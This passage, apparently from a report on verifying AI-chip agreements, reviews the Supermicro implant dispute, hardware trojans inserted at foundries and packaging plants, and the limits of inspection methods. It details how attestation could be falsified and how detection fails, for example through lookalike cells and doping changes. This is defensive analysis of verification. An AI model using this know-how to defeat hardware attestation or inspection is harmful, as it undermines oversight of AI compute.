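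### What the named experts said

Two people Bloomberg had named in support of its reporting publicly objected to how it used them, and a third distanced himself from the reporting. The most damaging objection came from Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security and had talked to Robertson in 2017 about how implants work in theory. After the story appeared, he said on a podcast that it was strange that Robertson's sources had confirmed "100% of what I described". AppleInsider's *Security researcher cited in Bloomberg's China spy chip investigation casts doubt on story's veracity* recounts that Robertson had no photographs of the chip and asked FitzPatrick in September 2018 what a signal amplifier or coupler looked like. FitzPatrick sent him a link to one in an online shop, and recognised the same part in the pictures Bloomberg published.

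Bloomberg answered that FitzPatrick was not among its 17 sources and that his quotation described a hypothetical attack. The pictures were illustrations, so using a catalogue part was not dishonest in itself, but some outside experts took the pictures as evidence. Hudson was impressed that the illustrator had put the chip exactly where he would have, and concluded that the article had gone through good technical review. He may be right, but a reporter who had spent a year asking specialists how they would carry out such an attack would also end up with a picture that specialists found convincing.

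FitzPatrick wrote on his own site, SecuringHardware, that he was confident there was "some truth" to the story and equally confident that details had been lost in the retelling. Joe Grand, another hardware specialist whom Bloomberg quoted, said his remarks were more than a year old and concerned how unlikely anyone was to find such an implant. He said he had seen no proof of this one.

Within days of its first story, Bloomberg published another, based on Yossi Appleboum's account of a manipulated network port in a Supermicro server. Appleboum runs Sepio Systems, which sells protection against hardware attacks. In ServeTheHome's *Yossi Appleboum on How Bloomberg is Positioning His Research Against Supermicro*, he said he had found such tampering in equipment from several vendors, that he guessed most of it happened after manufacture, and that Supermicro was "innocent". His business benefits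 if customers fear hardware attacks, so his claim that they are common needs independent support, but that interest gave him no reason to clear Supermicro.

### Could the implant have worked?

Engineers disagreed about whether the attack Bloomberg described was feasible, and the doubters may have had the weaker case. ServeTheHome found large gaps in its feasibility and argued that a well-run company would not let its management controllers reach the internet. Theodore Markettos of the University of Cambridge examined the published images and Supermicro's firmware in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*. He identified the board's model, noted that the illustrated chip was in a spare space beside the controller's memory, and found no sign that the controller checked a signature on its firmware. He saw "few facts, and much supposition" in the story but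 thought the mechanism made sense. Hudson added that an advanced implant could hide its messages in the server's ordinary traffic, so blocking the controller's own connection might not be enough.

Inserting the chip during manufacture looks like a strange choice, though. Hudson, who had visited circuit-board factories in China, thought that inspection machines comparing each bare board with its design file would catch extra wiring. Parts between the layers would have to go in at a stage where workers do not normally install any. Some implants would also probably reach other customers, who might find them. Hudson thought the NSA's method, interception in transit, suited such an implant better, partly because it makes the attacker hard to identify. FitzPatrick pointed out that an attacker could get much the same access by changing the controller's firmware remotely, since many controllers ran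 outdated software. The main advantage of an implant over that remote attack is that it may survive a firmware update.

Several people then built implants to show what was possible. Nicolas Oberli of Kudelski Security had a model of one for a network card within three weeks of the first story. Hackaday's *Building A Proof Of Concept Hardware Implant* reported that a small, cheap microcontroller could work as the implant, but an attacker would still have to fit it onto the card unnoticed.

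Hudson went further and attacked a management controller of the kind in the story. His device altered data on its way from the memory chip to the controller at start-up, which let him run his own code on the controller. It succeeded about half the time in simulation and about 1 time in 80 on real hardware, and it was slightly too big for the part he hoped to hide it in. He thought further engineering could solve both problems. Reading out the memory chip would not have exposed the device, because the device never changed the stored data.

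In October 2019 Wired reported that Monta Elkins of FoxGuard Solutions had taken control of a Cisco firewall by soldering a chip about five millimetres across onto its board. His tools and parts cost less than $200.

The demonstrations show that one skilled person can make a crude board implant, and a state could certainly make a good one. But the demonstrators didn't have to get a part past a manufacturer's inspections, corrupt four factories or keep the operation secret, and those parts of Bloomberg's account still lack support. The demonstrations make it more likely that somebody has used a board implant somewhere, but hardly more likely that Apple found one in 2015.

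### Lessons for a Verifier

Board implants would be a threat to an AI agreement. An attestation circuit on a separate security chip depends on the wiring between that chip and the rest of the machine. Hudson cites TPM Genie, a device from the security company NCC Group that sits between a computer's processor and its security chip. The processor and chip do not authenticate their messages to each other, so the device can interfere with measurements before the chip records them. The chip would then sign a false report with a genuine key. A cheating state could get the result it would want from a foundry trojan without involving a foundry.

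A Verifier has a better chance of catching a board implant because X-rays can image a motherboard without destroying it. NCC Group noted that if an attacker modifies a finished board, a trained eye can see the wires that connect the implant. An attacker can avoid the wires by changing the board's design before manufacture, but would then be trying to compromise every board of that design. Either way, the inspector needs to know which parts belong on the board. D'Antoine's harmless inductor shows how easily an outsider can misjudge a part without the design files, and Supermicro boards often have spare pads for parts that some versions leave out. A manufacturer's mistake and a deliberate backdoor can also look alike to an untrained eye, as Fisher notes in *Q&A*, an interview with FitzPatrick. Supermicro treats its complete board designs as trade secrets, so an agreement would have to give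 inspectors access to such files before any dispute began.

The Supermicro dispute lasted because the two sides had no evidence they could both examine. Bloomberg had sources it could not name, and the companies were trying to prove that something had not happened. Supermicro's shares fell sharply before recovering, and DCD reports that the company moved manufacturing out of China because its customers were worried. An accusation can therefore do a lot of damage without proof, and a state that wanted to leave an agreement or hurt a rival's supplier might knowingly make a false one. A true accusation could also fail if the accuser's intelligence service refused to reveal how it knew.

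Producing the board would help, but it might not settle the matter, because a chip soldered to a motherboard could have come from the factory, from someone who handled the shipment, or from the accuser. Appleboum said that if tampering happens in the factory, "there is a name and address to go back" to, but if it happens later there may be nobody to question. Parties to an agreement would need sealed reference boards from each production run and a record of who had handled the suspect board. Circuitry inside a die is much harder to find, but someone who intercepts a shipment can't add it, so an altered die would narrow the suspects to the people who designed or made the chip.

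## How hard is it to alter a chip during fabrication or packaging?

A skilled engineer who has the file for a finished chip layout can alter it without much difficulty. Researchers in Tallinn changed the layout of a small test chip in a little over an hour, using ordinary commercial design software, and every chip they tested leaked its secret key as planned. It is much less clear whether one person could get such a change through a working foundry unnoticed, or could understand an AI accelerator well enough to make it produce false attestations. Tampering during packaging has been studied less, and most claims about it rest on argument rather than experiments.

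### The Tallinn test chip

In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) describe a chip they designed at Tallinn University of Technology. A partner foundry made it in March 2021 using a 65 nm process, and testing began that July. The 65 nm figure refers to the process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Smaller numbers mean newer processes that fit more transistors into the same area. The chip held four encryption circuits, two for the widely used AES cipher and two for a smaller cipher called Present, each with its own trojan.

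After each encryption, the trojans drew slightly more or less current depending on the bits of the encryption key, so someone measuring the chip's power consumption could read the key. They never changed the result of an encryption, so the chip would have passed a test that only compared its outputs with those expected from the design.

The assumed attacker is one foundry employee who knows chip design, has modern design software and has only the finished layout from the customer. The employee doesn't need to understand the whole chip but must be able to recognise an encryption circuit in it. According to SoS-VO's *The Threat of Hardware Trojan Horses Is Bigger Than We Have Thought*, a summary of the Tallinn team's announcement, earlier work often assumed a highly resourceful adversary who could manipulate any circuit in many ways. The Tallinn team instead assumed a rogue employee with only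 a few hours to work.

Changing the layout for all four trojans took 1 hour and 11 minutes of computing time. This excludes the time needed to design the trojans and find the encryption circuits. Perez and Pagliarini thought the search time depended too much on the attacker's expertise to estimate. In simulations of the layouts they chose for the chip, the trojans raised the share of a circuit's area filled with gates by 1 to 3 percentage points for AES and by 11 to 12 for the smaller Present circuits.

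To test the result, the researchers loaded a key whose first eight bits they had chosen and measured the current. They could tell those bits apart on all 25 sample chips. One trojan was much weaker than planned, with steps of about 60 microamps instead of 200, but was still readable. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers could switch on one encryption circuit at a time. The strongest signal was about a quarter of a milliwatt in simulation. An H100 accelerator can draw 700 watts, nearly three million times as much, so the same signal would be far harder to detect there. A small security chip that does little besides hold keys would be much closer to the experiment.

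The researchers also designed the chip and inserted the trojans themselves. The foundry manufactured it from a file that already contained the trojans, so the experiment shows that the altered layout worked in silicon, but not that an employee could have altered the file inside the foundry.

### Earlier chips

Other groups had already put trojans into real chips, again by altering designs of their own. In 2009 Lang Lin and colleagues proposed a trojan that leaks keys through power consumption, and by 2013 Yu Liu, Yier Jin and Yiorgos Makris had demonstrated trojans in the silicon of wireless encryption chips. The best known example is A2, which a University of Michigan team that included Matthew Hicks published in 2016. The team assumed the attacker was at the fabrication stage and made a 65 nm processor with a trojan whose trigger could be as small as a single gate. Once triggered, the trojan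 gave an ordinary program full control of the processor. In 2020 Samaneh Ghandali and colleagues published a trojan that undermined an encryption circuit that had been mathematically proven secure against power measurement.

Perez and Pagliarini complain that several of these papers do not disclose how the researchers inserted the trojan or how long it took. Their group's earlier paper, *Side-Channel Trojan Insertion* (2021), called insertion effortless for a foundry insider but left fabricating a chip to future work. The Tallinn chip added a measured insertion time and working silicon. Perez's doctoral thesis, *Security-Aware Physical Synthesis of Integrated Circuits* (2023), reports that later work removed the need to find the target by eye, which makes the missing search time a weaker objection.

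### A contest on 7 nm layouts

The 65 nm process dates from the mid-2000s, and AI accelerators use much newer ones. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues tested trojan insertion at 7 nm, using a freely available academic description of such a process. In their contest, four teams of 23 designers in total spent an estimated 3,240 hours tightening the layouts of six encryption circuits to leave as little room as possible for additions. Three attackers then tried to add trojans.

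The attackers made 36 trojans, each of which added less than 0.5% to the number of standard cells, the ready-made gates that designers use to build a chip. They spent about 1,080 hours in total, or nine working weeks each. Like the Tallinn team, they assumed an attacker at the foundry, but the organisers also gave them the circuits' timing limits and told them which parts held sensitive data. A real attacker would have to work these out.

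Inserting a trojan into a layout was much easier than doing so without violating design rules or timing limits. A foundry cannot reliably manufacture a layout that breaks its design rules, such as minimum distances between wires, and a chip that misses its timing limits will make errors. With their most aggressive method, the attackers fitted every trojan into every protected layout. But in the layouts from the three best defending teams, only 1 of the 108 combinations of trojan and layout was free of violations. Improved methods raised this to 18 after the contest.

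Knechtel and colleagues' headline figure of 84% also counts cases whose remaining violations an engineer could repair by hand. They tried these repairs on some layouts and judged which of the rest were fixable, so the figure seems to be partly an estimate. Even so, three people beat most of the defences that 23 people had built, and each automated attempt took only tens of minutes. Packing a layout tightly evidently gives an attacker more work but does not keep a determined one out.

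Knechtel and colleagues did not have these chips made, leaving manufacturing and later inspection out of scope for technical and legal reasons. They acknowledge that ordinary testing might have exposed their trojans, which they had not designed to evade it.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The test circuits were much smaller than modern AI chips. The largest in the contest had about 264,000 standard cells, while a leading AI accelerator has tens of billions of transistors. Perez and Pagliarini expect the time for the change itself not to grow with the size of the chip, because the change is local, but the analysis beforehand does take longer on a larger chip. The Tallinn team used two servers and at most eight processors per task. Baker and colleagues quote an Amazon figure that design software uses 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores in parallel on a single modern chip. An employee who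 needed a large share of the foundry's computers for several days would be easier to notice than one who needed a workstation for an hour.

Foundries usually run at full capacity, and Perez and Pagliarini expect an attacker to have only the short period in which staff prepare a customer's layout for manufacture. They argue that the attack is realistic because they could carry it out quickly. That is fair for a chip like theirs, but nobody has published a comparable time for a layout as large as an accelerator's.

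The largest omission may be the work of understanding the target. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study commissioned by Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, separates trojans that require reverse engineering the design from those that do not. An attacker who skips the reverse engineering can always add something, but cannot predict the damage, and the trojan may never activate. To control the effect, the attacker must know what the circuit does, how the designer built it and where the customer will use it. The study's example is a trojan that stops a processor when it meets a particular sequence of instructions. The attacker would have to identify the type of processor, find the right part of it and know that the chip was going into, say, a radar.

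A state that wanted to cheat on an AI agreement would need this kind of control, because a random fault in an accelerator would only inconvenience its owner. To copy out a key, the attacker has to find where the chip stores it, which is roughly what the Tallinn experiment assumed. Making the attestation circuit report approved firmware while other firmware runs is harder, because the attacker has to understand how that circuit takes and stores its measurements. The layout is a poor guide because the wires in it are not named.

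An attacker could learn about a chip's design in other ways, however. Baker and colleagues cite reports that thieves have already taken much of the leading AI chip designers' intellectual property, and academics have worked out a good deal about NVIDIA's attestation from outside the company. Accelerators also stay in production for a year or more, which gives an attacker time to study one version and alter a later one. A state with a competent intelligence service could probably acquire the necessary knowledge in months if it spent enough money.

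Factories also test their chips. A foundry that found unexplained changes in power or yield on a valuable product would have commercial reasons to investigate, even if it did not suspect a trojan. All 25 of the Tallinn samples were fully functional, but the researchers did not have to meet a production line's requirements. How well testing and inspection catch altered chips is a separate question.

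### One insider or many?

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, assume that one person with access to the layout files can alter a chip. The attacker replaces some standard cells in the layout with others from the same foundry's library, and the foundry's normal process carries the change through to the wafer. The attacker could be an employee, or an outsider who intercepts the file on its way to the foundry or breaks into the system that stores it.

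One of the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed, who has experience in hardware manufacturing, gave a very different account. The expert said that many people at the manufacturer would by default know about a change to an existing chip's masks. The expert also said that software enforces approval requirements, the standard process includes a paper trail and several layers of sign-off, and staff physically test chips for anomalies.

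These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the change passes unnoticed through production. Their experiments concern microscope images of chips and provide no evidence about foundry controls. The interviewee was describing normal practice for changes to an existing chip. A new chip has no earlier masks, so if an insider altered its layout while preparing it for the first set, there might be no change request for anyone to approve. Outsiders do not know whether a particular foundry's software would record the edit, or whether anyone would check the record.

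An outsider who changed the file before it reached the foundry would bypass these controls, because staff would unknowingly approve the wrong file. If the design company sent a hash of the file separately, the foundry could check the file against it and detect the change. The hash would not help if someone altered the file after that check.

One skilled person could probably prepare the change, but a lone employee at a well-run foundry would run a serious risk of discovery. A government with power over the foundry's management would be in a better position, because it could order the change and give the people who approve it a harmless explanation. Very few of the many people recorded as knowing about the change would then know its purpose.

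The more people who know the purpose, the more likely it is that one of them will talk. If, for illustration, each had a 2% chance of reporting the plot, independently of the others, the chance of exposure would be 2% with one person, about 33% with 20 and about 64% with 50. The independence assumption favours the Verifier, since a state would choose and watch its accomplices. Baker and colleagues still count the chance of a report as a benefit of whistleblower programmes. They note that a state trying to get around on-chip checks might need staff to find hardware weaknesses or swap in a compromised design, and that any of them might disclose it.

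### Which companies would have to cooperate?

Rekhi and colleagues look at collusion between whole stages of the supply chain instead of individuals. In their analysis, someone can add a trojan during design, manufacturing or integration, which means combining the designer's own circuits with blocks from other suppliers. Companies don't strictly have to cooperate, because an adversary at any of the three stages could act alone. Rekhi and colleagues cite the Tallinn work as evidence that a manufacturer could. Their severity scores, out of 10, rank how much worse each partnership would be.

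| Partnership | Severity | What the partners bring |
|---|---|---|
| Designer and integrator | 8 | Knowledge of the circuit and control of the design before it reaches the foundry |
| Designer and manufacturer | Between 8 and 6 | Knowledge of the circuit and control of the masks |
| Integrator and manufacturer | 6 | A view of how the blocks fit together and control of the masks |

Part of the reasoning behind these scores is questionable. Rekhi and colleagues say that more colluders would insert more trojans, making it more likely that at least one goes undetected. That is a reasonable worry for an owner who removes each trojan when it is found, but a Verifier would need to find only one to reject the chip and accuse the Prover. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding any given trojan, three trojans would give them about a 27% chance of finding at least one, so a careful cheat would prefer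 one good trojan to several.

The table is simpler for AI accelerators because the company that designs the chip usually integrates it too. A state with influence over the foundry but not the designer would lack the partner with the most knowledge, though it might find a substitute in its own data centres, which have working chips. In a separate case study on theft of design secrets, Rekhi and colleagues judge that a manufacturer is a strong adversary even alone because it has seen so many designs, and a more dangerous one when it works with someone who has a working chip. They leave chip users out of the trojan analysis because a user cannot add a trojan to a finished chip.

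Under an AI agreement, though, the user is the Prover. A cheating Prover would have thousands of working accelerators to study and could send them any inputs a trigger required. It could also measure power next to the chip, which a payload like the Tallinn one depends on. An ordinary spy would struggle to get that kind of access to a customer's data centre. The scale does not include a partnership between foundry and Prover, but this is probably the most relevant partnership for a state that can influence a foundry and has its own accelerators.

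Rekhi and colleagues also call testing a security-critical stage, because a compromised tester could let trojans into the market. A foundry that inserts a trojan and tests its own wafers needs no extra accomplice for that testing. A separate company that tests the packaged chips would have to cooperate only if its tests would detect the trojan.

### Packaging

Sources disagree about whether a packaging plant can insert a trojan. Rekhi and colleagues write that insertion is possible only before packaging. Perez lists trojans as a threat during design and manufacturing, but mentions only reverse engineering and piracy for the test and packaging plant. *AuthenTree* (2025), a proposal for authenticating the dies in a package, says packaging facilities can insert trojans or tamper with how the dies fit together. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a trojan. A packaging plant has no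 practical way to add transistors to a finished die, but it could add another die to the package.

That possibility has grown because companies now build large chips from several smaller dies, often called chiplets, instead of one big die. They place the chiplets side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon whose wiring connects them. This is called 2.5D integration. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) note in *2.5D Root of Trust* that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia all sell products built from chiplets. The memory beside an AI accelerator is also a stack of dies.

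Splitting a chip into chiplets exposes signals that used to stay inside one die, because they now cross an interposer that another factory may have made. Williams and colleagues argue that security features such as trusted execution environments, which isolate sensitive computation from the rest of a processor, do not extend beyond the processor that contains them. Buying finished chiplets also weakens the defences against trojans. *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* (Shayan, Basu and Karri, 2020) points out that designers normally apply these defences during stages the buyer never sees.

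*Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems* (2022) demonstrates that a trojan in one chiplet could harm its neighbours by exploiting cache coherence, the rules by which several processors keep their copies of shared memory consistent. These rules do not check who has permission to use which memory, so the trojan can send messages that are valid under the rules and use them to read or overwrite another program's data. Williams and colleagues say the system as a whole would not detect anything wrong.

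This demonstrated a weakness in the memory rules without using a doctored package from an assembly plant. The attack also starts with a chiplet that somebody altered during design or fabrication, so packaging only extends the reach of an ordinary trojan. It suits packages that combine several processors better than a single accelerator die with memory beside it, because memory dies normally respond to requests rather than make them.

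Tampering by the packaging plant remains hypothetical. *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology* (2020), a survey, describes a "hypothesized attack" in which a malicious plant slips a thin extra chip between the target chip and its connections to the package. The extra chip would pass signals through while gaining access to all of them. The survey associates this concern with a compact style of packaging as well as with stacked dies, so it could apply to the small chips in a monitoring device as much as to accelerators.

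The hypothetical attack would not be cheap, because somebody would have to design the extra chip and have it made, though a different and much older foundry might be able to make it. The chip would also have to fit inside the package without disrupting the connections. In an accelerator, it could reveal the most if it sat between the main die and its memory. Baker and colleagues think that even an openly installed network tap would be very difficult to add there, partly because the memory shares the accelerator's package. A saboteur would face the same engineering problem and would also have to keep the chip hidden.

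A malicious chip added to an accelerator's package would be a poor way to steal an attestation key that never leaves the accelerator die. It might be better at interfering with data after the accelerator has checked it, much as a device spliced between a server's processor and its security chip can interfere with measurements. No one has publicly demonstrated this inside an accelerator's package.

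One advantage of tampering during packaging rather than fabrication is that an attacker can target particular chips. Altered masks affect every chip made with them, but a packaging plant handles chips one at a time and could tamper with a single batch if it knew where that batch was going. A Verifier that inspected samples from other batches would learn little about whether its own chips had been altered.

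Williams and colleagues say that nearly all chiplets in existing 2.5D systems come from one designer and one manufacturer, but they expect outsourcing to spread because it saves money. AI accelerators are already a partial exception, since their memory comes from other companies. Rekhi and colleagues left threats from stacking and combining dies to future work, so NIST has not yet ranked how dangerous a colluding packager would be.

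## Can inspection and testing find an altered chip?

Inspection can sometimes find an altered chip if the inspector has the chip's layout file and is allowed to destroy the chip. In the most informative public trial, researchers used an electron microscope to search four chips for 40 small changes and found 37. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, and AI accelerators are made with processes several generations newer than that chip's. Tests that leave the chip working are less reliable at finding small trojans. Inspectors also have to choose which chips to examine, because a foundry could alter only some of them.

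### Tests that leave the chip working

A functional test, like those foundries run on finished wafers, finds a trojan only if one of the test inputs triggers it. Suppose a tester could set the wires inside a chip directly and try a billion combinations a second. A trigger connected to 32 wires, like the toy trojan described earlier, would go off within about four seconds. A trigger connected to 64 wires might take 585 years.

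Testers therefore concentrate on the rarest conditions. Jain and colleagues' survey describes one method that generates inputs for every trigger with a single condition. Those inputs also set off many triggers that need several conditions. But the number of possible triggers grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so tests cannot cover them all on a large design. According to the same survey, such tests also miss triggers that need a sequence of events or a slow build-up of charge.

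A trojan may still leave physical traces. Its gates draw a little current, and connecting it to a wire slows that wire slightly. Testers can measure a chip's power use, timing, heat or radio emissions and compare them with those of a golden chip, a sample they know is unaltered. Ordinary variation between chips makes this comparison harder. Wu, Ganesan and colleagues point out in *TPAD* (2015) that such methods cannot detect a sufficiently small trojan and raise false alarms about clean chips.

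Finding a golden chip may be harder still. If the foundry used altered masks for its whole output, no golden chip exists. An inspector could delayer a few chips, find nothing and treat the rest of the batch as golden, but this fails if the foundry altered only part of the batch.

Some researchers have tried to detect trojans without a golden chip. Jain and colleagues describe a team that divided a chip into segments and compared those that ought to draw equal power. Testing one segment at a time also makes a trojan a larger share of the measurement. *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?* (Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn, 2025) describes another group that predicted a chip's radio emissions from its design code. That method needs a shielded laboratory and may miss a trojan that barely changes the emissions.

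### Looking into a chip without destroying it

Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a laser can reach the transistors from the back of the chip. Jain and colleagues describe how an inspector can use this to look for suspicious flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit. Designers link a chip's flip-flops into a chain so that the factory can test them. The inspector first runs the chip normally and images the spots that switch in time with the clock, which reveals all the flip-flops. The inspector then feeds alternating ones and zeros through the chain, which reveals only the flip-flops in it. Any flip-flop that appears only in the first image is suspect.

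An attacker could hardly hide an extra flip-flop by adding it to the chain, because the chip would then fail its factory tests. The method needs no golden chip, but it can't find a trojan that stores nothing, such as the two-gate toy trojan. A related laser technique reads the state of individual transistors, which can expose dormant circuits, but Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues note that it requires taking the chip off its board and often out of its package.

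Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, mapped a chip's magnetic fields by placing a small diamond on it. Defects in the diamond glow differently depending on the magnetic field, so a camera could record the pattern of currents underneath in one to five minutes, at about 6 micrometres per pixel. Software then grouped the maps without labels showing which were clean. It could pick out trojans whose triggers took up as little as 0.5% of the circuit.

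That is a good result for a method that leaves the chip working, but the conditions were easy. The researchers used a programmable chip with its package opened and loaded it with clean or altered circuits, so they haven't shown that the method works on a chip altered in a factory. In an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors, 0.5% would be hundreds of millions of transistors, although the limit may depend more on the local current than on the size of the whole chip. Sorting also presumably requires a mixture of clean and altered chips, so it wouldn't work if the foundry had altered them all.

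X-rays exposed the bugs in the Moscow typewriters, but transistors are far smaller than typewriter parts. Dorschel and colleagues write that X-ray images sharp enough to check a die have so far required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Infrared cameras are much easier to obtain. Wu and colleagues put the cameras' resolution at 2 to 3 micrometres, which is enough to compare the total area of circuitry with the layout file but not to recognise a single gate.

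Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues reviewed the available methods from the perspective of an organisation that buys programmable chips and concluded that none was feasible for such a buyer. A Verifier would be worse off than a buyer in one respect, because the Prover has the chips and might not want anyone to find the trojan.

### The 2023 blind trial

Delayering gives much stronger evidence. An inspector removes the chip's layers one by one, images each and compares the images with the layout file. In a cheaper version, the inspector photographs only the lowest layer, where the transistors are, from the back of the chip. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this version in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023).

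Thorben Moos had designed four chips during his doctorate at Ruhr University Bochum and had them manufactured at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, so the team had both the chips and their layout files. Because the chips were already finished, Moos altered the files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. His colleagues then searched for mismatches without knowing what he had changed or where. Altering the files rather than the chips makes little difference to this test, because an inspector looks for differences between the two.

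For each chip, Moos changed the file at ten random positions. Four changes imitated an added cell by showing a filler cell, which only plugs a gap, where the chip had a working one. The other six imitated a replaced cell by naming a different cell from the one on the chip. The 40 changes across the four chips affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

The searchers milled away the packaging, etched away the silicon from the back and took several thousand microscope images. Software joined the images, aligned them with the layout file and cropped out each cell. Filler cells have no vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, so the software looked for added cells by checking for vias where the file showed filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference image of the type named in the file.

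The table gives the results and those of a 2026 re-analysis of the same images that covered only replaced cells. The false alarms in the table are from the search for replaced cells.

| Process | Cells on the chip | Imaging time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
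| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The 2023 search for added cells produced another 21 false alarms, 17 of them at 28 nm. That brought the total to 517, which is small compared with 3.4 million cells, but someone has to check each one. On the 28 nm chip, the software flagged 360 unaltered cells and 7 altered ones, so an analyst would have looked at about 50 cells for each altered cell found. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. At 28 nm, a speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells.

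The trial probably understates what a well-equipped inspector could do. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, said that better microscopes for this purpose already exist, and a clean room would keep off the dust. But the trial may also overstate how well the method works, because Moos placed his changes at random instead of choosing ones that would be hard to see. The images also covered only the lowest layers, so they would not have shown a trojan made entirely of changes to the wiring above.

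### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues, most of them at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, wanted to know why the 28 nm chip had been so difficult to inspect. A better microscope would solve the problem if the images were poor, but not if the cells themselves looked alike.

They represented each type of cell by the positions of its vias. For each type, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the noise. They then scored pairs of types from 0 to 1 by the share of vias that matched. Two variants of one gate, for instance, shared 12 of their 16 distinct via positions and scored 0.75. The detection software flagged a cell if another type fitted it clearly better than the type named in the layout file.

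On the 2023 images, this method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the earlier software had missed. Dorschel and colleagues write that it reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but by their counts false alarms fell on only two. They rose slightly on the 40 nm chip and by a very large amount on the 65 nm chip, where bright flaws in the images looked like vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together, since the two tend to fail for different reasons.

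Finding 24 out of 24 is less conclusive than it sounds. The results of the original trial were already public, so this was not a new blind test. Even in a blind test, a method that misses a tenth of all changes would find 24 in a row about 8% of the time.

More importantly, some cells with different functions have identical via patterns. The 28 nm library had five such pairs, the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each, and the 65 nm library had none, although its closest pair scored 0.97. Most of the identical pairs have opposite functions. At 28 nm, for example, some buffers, which pass a signal on unchanged, look the same from behind as some inverters, which flip it. Sharpening the images would not distinguish them by their vias. If an attacker swapped one for the other, the software could do no better than chance at identifying the cell. Moos's random changes evidently never included such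 a swap.

The researchers altered the layout of a small open-source processor. Replacing three cells in a 65 nm version, or two in a 28 nm version, gave every program full privileges. They did not manufacture either version. They concede that the trojan had no trigger, so any program that attempted something the processor should have refused would expose it. A version that stayed hidden until triggered would need many more replacements, giving an inspector more chances to notice one.

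A designer can remedy this with little overhead by telling the design software not to use any cell that has a lookalike. The attacker can still insert those cells, but they will look different from the genuine cells they replace. On the 28 nm processor, banning all nine affected cell types increased area by 0.013% and power by 0.022%, and worsened timing by 0.047%. The overhead could be higher for accelerators, which run many times faster than that processor's 50 MHz. But an attestation circuit is a small part of a chip, so the overhead would have to be much higher to become a serious objection.

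The designer must do this before manufacture, so it cannot help with chips already in data centres. Dorschel and colleagues also want foundries to design their libraries so that no two cells share a via pattern, which would protect even customers who have not considered the problem.

Some changes would still go undetected. A foundry can alter a transistor's doping, the impurities that determine how it behaves, without changing its shape. Some electron microscope techniques can make doping visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to use over an entire die, and left such attacks out of their study.

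### From 28 nm to an AI accelerator

No newer public trial on manufactured chips seems to have replaced the 2023 one. In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues still described its images as one of the few open resources of their kind. The contest that Knechtel and colleagues ran on 7 nm layouts produced no chips, so it could not test microscope inspection. Estimating how well inspection works on an accelerator therefore requires extrapolating from 28 nm.

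Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become harder to tell apart as processes shrink. The average similarity between two cells was about 0.5 at 28 nm, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 on the three older processes, and they suspect that tighter packing forces cells into more regular patterns. The prediction is plausible, but it rests on one 28 nm library, and the older processes showed no steady trend, since the 40 nm library had the fewest close lookalikes. They also expect their method to work at smaller sizes as long as the vias stay clearly visible and differ between cells. A foundry or a designer with the library files could check how similar the cells are on a current process without opening a chip, because the scoring works equally well on via positions taken from the files.

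An accelerator's size may be a bigger obstacle. The team needed about 36 hours to image 0.96 square millimetres of the 28 nm chip, and an H100 die measures about 814 square millimetres. At the same rate, one microscope would need three and a half years to image one die and about a thousand years to image 300. The H100's smaller features would also need sharper images, which normally take longer to capture. Industrial microscopes are faster and an inspectorate could buy many of them, but it would need several hundred times the imaging capacity to inspect hundreds of accelerators completely and routinely.

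False alarms also increase with the number of cells. The re-analysis produced 91 among 1.5 million cells at 28 nm. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 62,000, each of which might need to be checked again.

An inspector could save most of this work by examining only the most important part of the die. If the attestation circuit and its surroundings took up 5 square millimetres, imaging them at the 2023 rate would take about eight days. The attacker could respond by putting the trojan elsewhere, such as in the circuits that deliver firmware to the part that measures it. Still, a trojan that corrupts attestations has to connect to the attestation path at some point, so partial inspection would narrow the attacker's options. Ilhan and colleagues similarly argue for reserving the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage, because no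 single countermeasure protects well enough.

Separate security chips and the chips in a network tap are much smaller than accelerators, so the 2023 trial is a fairly good guide for them if they are made with comparable processes.

### Chips that check themselves

Inspection can clear only the chips an inspector has examined. Wu and colleagues at Stanford University instead proposed Trojan Prevention and Detection (TPAD), a scheme in which every chip checks its own results for as long as it runs.

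For each block of logic, the designer adds a second circuit that receives the same inputs and predicts a few check bits, which are a short summary of what the block's output should be. On every clock cycle, a third circuit calculates the check bits of the actual output and raises an alarm if they differ from the prediction. Computer engineers have long used this technique against accidental faults, but a foundry could defeat the ordinary version by altering the block and its predictor in the same way.

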